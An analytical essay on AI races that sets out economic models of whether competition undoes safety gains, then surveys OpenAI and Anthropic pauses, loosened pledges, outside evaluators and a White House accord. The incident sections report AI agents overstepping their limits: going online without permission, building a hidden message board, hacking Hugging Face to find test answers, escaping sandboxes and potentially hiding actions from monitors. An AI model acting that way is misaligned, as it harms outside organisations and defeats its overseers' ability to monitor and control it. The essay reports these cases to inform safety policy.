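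Suppose the race is short and the final prize far outweighs what developers earn along the way. Two unsafe developers earn *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their earnings with probability 1 − *p*, so safe development is better for both when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. That isn't enough to make it spread, because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe rival. Safe strategies win out only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent:

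| Chance of a setback from unsafe development | What developers do | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners, and earn more on average | Lowers their earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners, though all would do better if all were safe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Stay safe | Little or none |

In a long race, the prize is distant and everyday earnings matter more. Safe strategies then do well even at lower levels of risk, especially if unsafe developers are likely to get caught. Developers are therefore most tempted to cut corners when they believe the race is nearly over, as they may during the transition period.

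Because of these thresholds, making unsafe development less dangerous can cause more harm than it prevents. When unsafe development leads to a setback 80 percent of the time, developers in the model mostly stay safe and setbacks are rare. If engineers cut that figure to 40 percent without making safe development any faster, most developers cut corners and many of them suffer setbacks.

But these zones apply better to business failures than to catastrophes, because Han and colleagues judge outcomes by what the developers earn. They found the same pattern when setbacks also hurt the other racers, but they still didn't count harm to people outside the race. A 30 percent chance of killing millions of bystanders would fall in the zone where regulation seems harmful, so the zones can't tell a government whether to regulate such a risk.

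### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game.

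In each round, the two players earned 1 unit each if both chose to be safe and 2 each if both chose to be unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, which was far more than their other earnings. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

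| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they weren't. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

These failed predictions bear on whether people waste a safety gain. At the average rates in the table, a winner in the 60 percent group faced about a 33 percent chance of a setback, compared with about 6 percent in the 10 percent group. If the 10 percent group had been as careful as the 60 percent group, its figure would have been just under 6 percent, so more reckless play cancelled only about 3 percent of the benefit. The comparison is rough, because the researchers recruited the 10 percent group later and separately, and the difference in behaviour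 was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for factors such as age and nationality.

The finding in the title came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just chosen safe, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 34 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into about 57 percent. The result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move. By contrast, players who had just chosen unsafe were estimated to be somewhat less likely to do so again if they were further behind.

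A rival's choices had a more consistent effect. When players had just chosen safe and the race was otherwise level, their odds of choosing unsafe next were about 84 percent higher if their opponent had just chosen unsafe. This suggests that carelessness can spread between competitors. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The experiment's setbacks also hurt only the winner, unlike an AI catastrophe, which would hurt everyone.

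### Keeping the safeguards and speeding up

A company that keeps all its safeguards can still lose their benefit by developing AI faster. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, introduces a tool built by Robert Trager and four colleagues for exploring this problem. The paper describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and assumes that every company and government learns of it.

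A safety breakthrough may not make the world safer, because developers may respond by pushing performance further. Suppose risk is proportional to performance, and the breakthrough halves the risk at every level. A developer that then raises performance by 50 percent keeps only half of the safety gain, and one that doubles performance keeps none of it. A developer without rivals might do this too, but competition increases the reward for doing so. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to plan how to use and govern that research.

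Gan estimates how strong this response could be among companies racing from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. In his model, the hazard rate at any moment is:

hazard rate = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly state risk at the current level of capability. Step risk is *k* × *v*, where *k* is the danger per unit of new capability and *v* is how fast capability grows. Both *h* and *k* change as models improve. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both kinds of risk. A year of safety research at the initial level of effort adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. During a pause, *v* is zero, so there is no step risk. State risk continues but falls as researchers learn more.

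Three companies divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Gan compares this race with a common rule, a single limit on capability research that binds every company. Under the best rule for the three companies together, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing company would delay another month only for a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Roughly 0.0025 of this makes up for waiting longer for profits, another 0.005 is needed because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 0.075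 comes from the contest for the prize.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
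| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that gives 69 months nearly halts capability research. The last row is probably closer to what politicians might accept, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### How much of the gain the faster race takes back

If every company had to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent and kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent under Gan's equations. But the added safety also makes speed less risky, so the companies would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety requirement, it would be 4.1 percent.

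The faster race undoes about a quarter of the reduction. By the earlier formula for time bought, with a hazard rate that doubles every four months, the requirement gains about 3.4 months instead of 4.7. The period also ends after about 16 months instead of 18. So the requirement makes catastrophe less likely but leaves less calendar time for legislation or diplomacy.

Companies also speed up when safety research improves. If each month of research yielded 25 percent more knowledge and companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, from 25 to 100 percent, the faster race undoes between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

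In the case where safety gets 25 percent of computing power, capability research takes the other 75 percent, leaving none for customers. Gan's companies can do this because he doesn't include customer revenue in their goals. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its computers, so it probably couldn't speed up as much.

He also finds that full open publication would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every company published its capability discoveries immediately, all would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each company's research would also make that shared frontier riskier, so no company could ignore two thirds of the danger it caused. Partial openness would slow the race less, because a delay in publishing would give the discoverer a head start and companies could keep their best work private. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the companies published,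 but Gan's model leaves this out.

### What Gan's numbers depend on

The paper is a preprint by one economist, who used an AI system to help with the algebra and code and says he checked its work. He calls the figures illustrative. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed, without deriving it from data, that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, then set how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that real companies race this hard.

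No reward for speed makes the assumed race an equilibrium if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Some forecasters expect a period that short. If Gan keeps the reward for speed at its original value and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the companies race as fast as they can.

The general pattern is more robust than the exact figures. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. That is still a large reduction, but it is only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

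Two simplifications matter more for safety engineering. Each company picks one level of capability research and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't slow down when a rival does. Companies also can't cut their safety research, so the loss of a quarter to a third that Gan finds comes only from speeding up. The loss in a real race could be larger if companies also cut safety work.

### Losing the lead

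Developers often say that if they slow down, somebody worse will win. This concern applies mainly to measures that delay capabilities. A company can add a monitor that needs few resources without delaying its releases or losing its lead, but holding a training run for three months would shorten that lead by three months.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous the rival is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company has a 90 percent chance of reaching AGI first and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it does. If its rival would have a 50 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is 23 percent. If the careful company slows down enough to cut its own risk to 5 percent, but its chance of arriving first falls to 60 percent, the total is still 23 percent, because the rival's greater chance of arriving first cancels the whole gain. If the careful company's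 chance of arriving first falls only to 75 percent, the total drops to about 16 percent.

In Gan's model, one company's restraint helps a little. When one of the three cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. With one fewer serious competitor, each already has a better chance of winning the prize, so it gains a little less from speeding up. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule holding all three to that level would achieve. But the model assumes that all the companies are equally dangerous at a given speed, so the result doesn't cover the case in which a careful company loses its lead to a reckless one.

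Some of the most feared rivals are abroad. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that being overtaken is a real danger in a race between the United States and China. They think racing adds two other dangers, war and the loss of human control over AI, and point out that the United States might not win. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American haste could push China into racing.

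### When shared danger stops the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about self-interested companies. It models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

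If the danger above the threshold is low, both firms race, which is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or pace themselves. If the danger is high, racing can't last, because a firm gains more by stopping than by staying level with its rival. The leader then pauses until safety or the other firm catches up. Once the firms are level, they advance only as fast as safety does.

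In the simplest version, the hazard rate is constant whenever a firm is above the threshold. Two firms that start at the threshold are then better off both keeping to the pace of safety than both racing only if the hazard rate exceeds the monthly profit growth that racing adds. If profits would grow by 4 percent a month at full speed and 2 percent at the pace of safety, the hazard rate must be above 2 percent a month. Even then, the firms might race because each may expect the other to.

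The effect of safety work therefore depends on its type. Faster progress on alignment raises the threshold more quickly and makes pacing easier to sustain. A monitor or containment system that only reduces the danger of running ahead of the threshold makes pacing harder to sustain, because it weakens the firms' reason to stop. It could move them from a situation where only pacing lasts to one where racing is possible again.

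The companies in Gan's model keep racing at a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which seems to contradict this result. The main difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond, while each company in Gan's model must commit to one level of research. Gan's model also includes a prize for finishing early. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms earn profits for as long as they avoid disaster, so each has more to lose by going too fast. Real companies have both incentives, and they can respond to a rival whose progress they can see.

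Developers often can't see how capable their rivals' models are, because a company may use its best model internally long before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder when capabilities take longer to become visible, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities increases the danger, but in their model teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic for companies that release models every few months and can change course.

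The hopeful result also requires the firms to agree roughly on how great the danger is, and no one has measured a hazard rate that could settle a disagreement. A firm that believes the risk is low will race even if the true risk is high enough to make stopping the better choice.

### Part of the gain, or all of it?

Competition probably undoes part of a safety gain in most cases. A company can speed up in response only if the risk was holding it back. One that already develops as fast as its computers and staff allow can't speed up, so a safeguard that doesn't slow it down keeps its full effect. Somewhat cautious companies have the most restraint to lose, and Gan's estimate of a quarter to a third applies to them.

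Under narrower conditions, a race can cancel the whole gain or even leave things worse than before. The safeguard may have removed the danger that kept everyone careful, as in the example of setbacks falling from 80 to 40 percent. A company may also lose its lead by adopting the safeguard, when its rival is much more dangerous and close enough to take advantage. Or the safeguard may slow development so much that a company in a close race drops it, in which case the gain was small to begin with.

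Developers in a race are therefore most likely to keep the safeguards that barely slow them down, and these mainly postpone the first catastrophe. Long delays in capability are much harder for one company to sustain, because it loses more of its lead with each extra month. The estimates suggest that limits binding every competitor are a better way to achieve those delays.

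## What have AI companies done with their safeguards under competition?

The record of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 offers a partial check on what the models of an AI race predict. Both companies held back some of their work in that time, and both loosened earlier promises about when they would do so. These are the main decisions, mostly as the companies described them:

| Date | Company | Action | Duration | Outcome |
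|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | No end date | OpenAI may lower its requirements later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | No end date | Pausing became a matter of judgement |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI | Paused employees' access to a model built to work alone for long periods | Unpublished | New tests and stronger safeguards |
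| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed with tighter isolation and monitoring |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Held its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Restarted under new security requirements |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Slowed the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | About four weeks | Released on 3 September, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted |
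| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Halted cyber evaluations and paused some training environments | Weeks | METR began investigating Claude's escapes from test environments |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October after repairs |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The planned release did not go ahead |

None of OpenAI's dated holds on training lasted six weeks, whereas the two loosened promises had no end date.

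### Promises with a way out

Rodriguez writes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She attributes the clause to commercial pressure, because every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people break into computer networks, attackers can use that one, and OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same requests. The clause makes much less sense for misalignment. Suppose two companies each have a hazard rate of 2 percent a month without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them (invented figures). Their combined rate is about 1 percent if both use safeguards, 2.5 percent if only one does and 4 percent if neither does. Each company's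 safeguards remove 1.5 percentage points whatever its rival does, although they are harder to maintain when the rival has none.

A threat to match a careless rival might also discourage carelessness, since the rival would gain less from it. This works only if the rival expects OpenAI to follow through and would mind if it did. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, played for money, players were more likely to turn unsafe after their opponent had. OpenAI's clause allows the company to react the same way.

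Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such a pledge is hardest to keep in a close race, but it was the promise most likely to delay dangerous capabilities.

Neither change proves that a company removed a safeguard. Anthropic halted some work that summer, although its old pledge no longer bound it. Its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But employees and customers, who could once have held the company to a rule, now have to rely on its managers to choose to pause each time.

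### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of OpenAI's pauses came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when the company was training research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another but found ways to do both. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. Their staff closed the security holes they had found, and hacking tests resumed.

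Within days the agents had rebuilt the message board. Many were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and some looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and they later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security team received an alert about its agents on 19 July and connected them to the attack the next day.

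OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped this, but it ran the agents in these tests without the instructions and controls that customers' versions have. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, those instructions and the surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company used what it learned from the attack to make the monitors better at recognising such behaviour.

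Existing methods could have covered this gap, so it is a good case for examining the effect of competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, internal use and frontier training runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a company could leave some tests unmonitored to save money even if it had no rivals. But the New York Times reported that executives cited release dates when two employees warned them about poor monitoring, which suggests that competition made the gap harder to close.

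OpenAI then changed its rules to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever an Astra-class model uses tools at all. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues had found such rules missing from AI companies' public documents.

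These changes should postpone the first catastrophe from models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the changes only after the attack. A team inside the company had seen the first signs in late May, and OpenAI could have learned the same lesson from those.

### What the pauses covered

OpenAI's August pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. OpenAI told readers of its newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and smaller training runs and tests continued. Some capability research could therefore go on, so it is hard to estimate how much the pause delayed future models.

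The company used some of the time to move staff to security and alignment work, and it prioritised safety research when transferring projects to more secure systems. It also tested its models' behaviour in smaller experiments before resuming the largest run. This bought time in the sense that the company did more safety work before the next step in capability, and even a short pause can be useful in this way.

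OpenAI has described the setback to its frontier research as great, without giving a figure. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. In the same report, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI safety matters more than any company's momentum. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after that interview, while still holding back some smaller experiments.

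Within weeks there was another escape, despite the repairs made in August. A research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming training on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. The large run had restarted only about three weeks earlier.

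During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and get online. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its shutdown systems. The exercise is good evidence that 11 days of concentrated work can remove real dangers, and that many dangers had remained after the first round of work.

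The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in late October. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those notices give other companies a chance to check their defences, and they suggest that Hugging Face was far from the only organisation affected.

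A model covered by both of OpenAI's pauses would have lost about 25 days of training between 20 July and 1 October, a third of that period. If a company releases a new model every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of the time between releases. The delay is noticeable but far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

Such a pause may also get harder to repeat. Rodriguez cites OpenAI's claim that its agents put in about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. If a rival had fully automated its research, a company that paused for a month could fall several months behind. Pausing would then set a company back further just as the dangers that call for it became more serious.

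### Why they stopped

Even if OpenAI had cared only about profit, it would have had good reasons to pause in July. Its agents had broken into another firm and gained control of OpenAI's own research systems, which exposed the company to lawsuits, theft and regulation. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how much commercial advantage OpenAI would give up for safety alone. The same is true of the September pause and Anthropic's halts, which also followed escapes by the companies' own models.

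Other decisions are better evidence because no outsider had yet been hurt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees first used a model that could work on hard problems for very long periods, it behaved in unwanted ways that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI had limited and monitored its use, so staff could see the problem and pause access while they wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards. This is close to how safety engineers would want a company to introduce a new system. But the model was in internal use, so pausing it probably cost OpenAI less than withdrawing a product would have.

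Astra is a similar case with more money at stake. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the unfinished model. Its safety framework then required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI informed the government voluntarily. Only 18 days before the announcement, OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Astra had played no part in that attack, but a second hacking scandal would have been very damaging.

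The clearest act of restraint was OpenAI's decision to give up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found faults in the model. No customer had used it yet. OpenAI probably also had a commercial motive, since businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or ignores its instructions. The decision didn't necessarily delay the next model.

The record suggests that competing AI companies stop for a few weeks when a danger has become obvious, and resume once they have dealt with the faults they know about. This doesn't fit the simplest account of a race, in which competitors never stop. But nobody has yet seen a leading company stop for a year because it lacked an argument that its next model would be safe.

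### Releasing Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had much better evidence of good behaviour than it had for earlier models, but little assurance that the evidence could be trusted. The company formally rated Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" on 1 September but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an almost fivefold drop in the failure rate. OpenAI also added further filters and monitoring for customers.

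The release began two days later. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers. Here too its motives are hard to separate, because it gave up sales by restricting those features but was also seeking customers for defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune (2026) describes as a critical source of revenue for the company.

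According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The testers' published statements are more limited. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had not tested whether the model could actually do so, and "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". The institute couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo's three days of testing were also inconclusive.

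Neither group called Astra unsafe or claimed to have shown it was safe. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model might evade monitors if it tried. The company was confident in releasing Astra because the worrying results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and other tests suggested it was less likely than its predecessor to break rules. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warnings about the limits of those other tests.

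Whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company may release a model unless somebody shows it is dangerous, the decision was reasonable, and the new model was better on most measures than the one it replaced. If the company must show that the model is safe, as the stricter rule behind safety cases requires, the unfinished tests were a reason to wait. Waiting a few more weeks would have let UK AISI complete its work, and would have set OpenAI back little compared with the pauses it had just accepted. No published document shows that fear of losing ground to rivals determined the release date, but a developer without rivals would have had much less reason to give its testers so little time.

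### How far outsiders got inside

Embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, could help with this problem. They would not have to wait until a few days before a release to start work. Anthropic promised such access in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on. By mid-November each company had an arrangement in place:

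| | METR at Anthropic | Four outside groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Each group gets selected models, data, documents and conversations with researchers, according to its task |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to internal messages, and limits on which staff the assessors can talk to |
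| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Particular questions about training, alignment tests, monitoring and models' internal workings |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Terms differ. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, while Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to the original promise, apart from the ban on studying model architecture. A model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning people can read, so evaluators may sometimes need the information that a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

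Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even without such ties, an evaluator knows that the company chose it and could choose somebody else next time.

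OpenAI falls further short of its promises. Mowshowitz welcomes its choice of assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's. Transluce, which will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, has only six weeks for its first assessment. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement he compares to contract work. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment but will start with one large training run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

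In his last week at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers the company dismissed in October, saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The terms may still improve, since OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

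Mowshowitz's most important complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In the July attack, OpenAI's monitors could apparently have detected the dangerous behaviour, but nobody had switched them on for the tests where it occurred. An assessor who studied only the quality of the monitors could have rated them well in June without checking whether OpenAI used them.

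### A race to the top?

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a responsible company publishes its safety methods and attracts talented people by using them, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down what persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its principles.

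This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But he gives no figures and doesn't compare practices that candidates mentioned with those they didn't. It is also easier to show interest in a practice than to adopt it. Mowshowitz points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its principles, so rivals may overestimate how much those principles matter in recruiting.

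Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's deeper objection to the strategy is that Anthropic therefore encourages two races at once, one towards better safety practice and another towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best current safety practice is far from adequate. Amodei also says that a company can set an example without leading, though less effectively, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place.

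Whether the trade is bad depends on how much Anthropic improves safety across the industry and how much it speeds up capabilities. If Anthropic's example halved every company's hazard rate, and the rate doubled every four months, the industry would gain four months. Anthropic's presence at the frontier would cancel that gain if it brought each dangerous level of capability forward by four months. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and Amodei's hiring stories concern only the effect on safety.

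Embedded evaluators are the best recent test of Amodei's claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, copied Anthropic's promise at once, as Amodei would predict. Two months later, OpenAI had granted much narrower access than he promised. It linked its programme to the White House accord that AI companies had signed in September and didn't mention Altman's pledge, so government pressure may partly explain the access it did grant.

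Amodei's mechanism also depends on practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily learn which company has let METR into its offices, but can't find out which internal tests a company runs without monitors, and so can't reward a company for adding monitors.

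## Which rules or agreements could protect the time gained?

Job candidates and customers can reward only the safety practices they can see. An inspector with legal powers could check the rest, and a rule that binds every developer would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Such a rule can require more safety work or limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, racing companies sped up, which cancelled about a quarter of the benefit of a shared safety requirement. A shared limit on capability research prevented this loss. Many proposals for governing AI contain no such limit.

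### Evaluators who could confirm a slowdown

Amodei's plan, published in September 2026, has three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doesn't think the steps have to come strictly in that order.

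Under his proposal, the evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods and finished models. Their main use for pacing would be to let others verify a slowdown, since none of these tasks makes a company slow down or do more safety work. For example, if every company promised to wait two months before using a new model in its own research, each would suspect its rivals of starting early, and an evaluator could check the access logs to see whether they had.

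Anthropic's latest delay shows why this is useful. In November the company announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. A blogger who works with coding agents objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

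METR's staff at Anthropic have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, so they could probably confirm the dates. They would find it harder to judge whether Anthropic restarted too soon, unless the company had written down beforehand what it was waiting for.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, which can order a bank to change, while an AI company chooses its own evaluators, who can't order it to change. Even bank supervisors can fail to use their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

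### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes much of the text, each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

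- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

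These promises concern safety effort, but they don't limit how fast a company develops AI or set a minimum for its safety spending.

They do address the fault behind the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider checking whether OpenAI's monitoring was "operating as intended" should have noticed that it was missing from those tests. None of the four outside projects at OpenAI has the task of checking this, so a company that took the accord literally would have to do more than OpenAI has so far.

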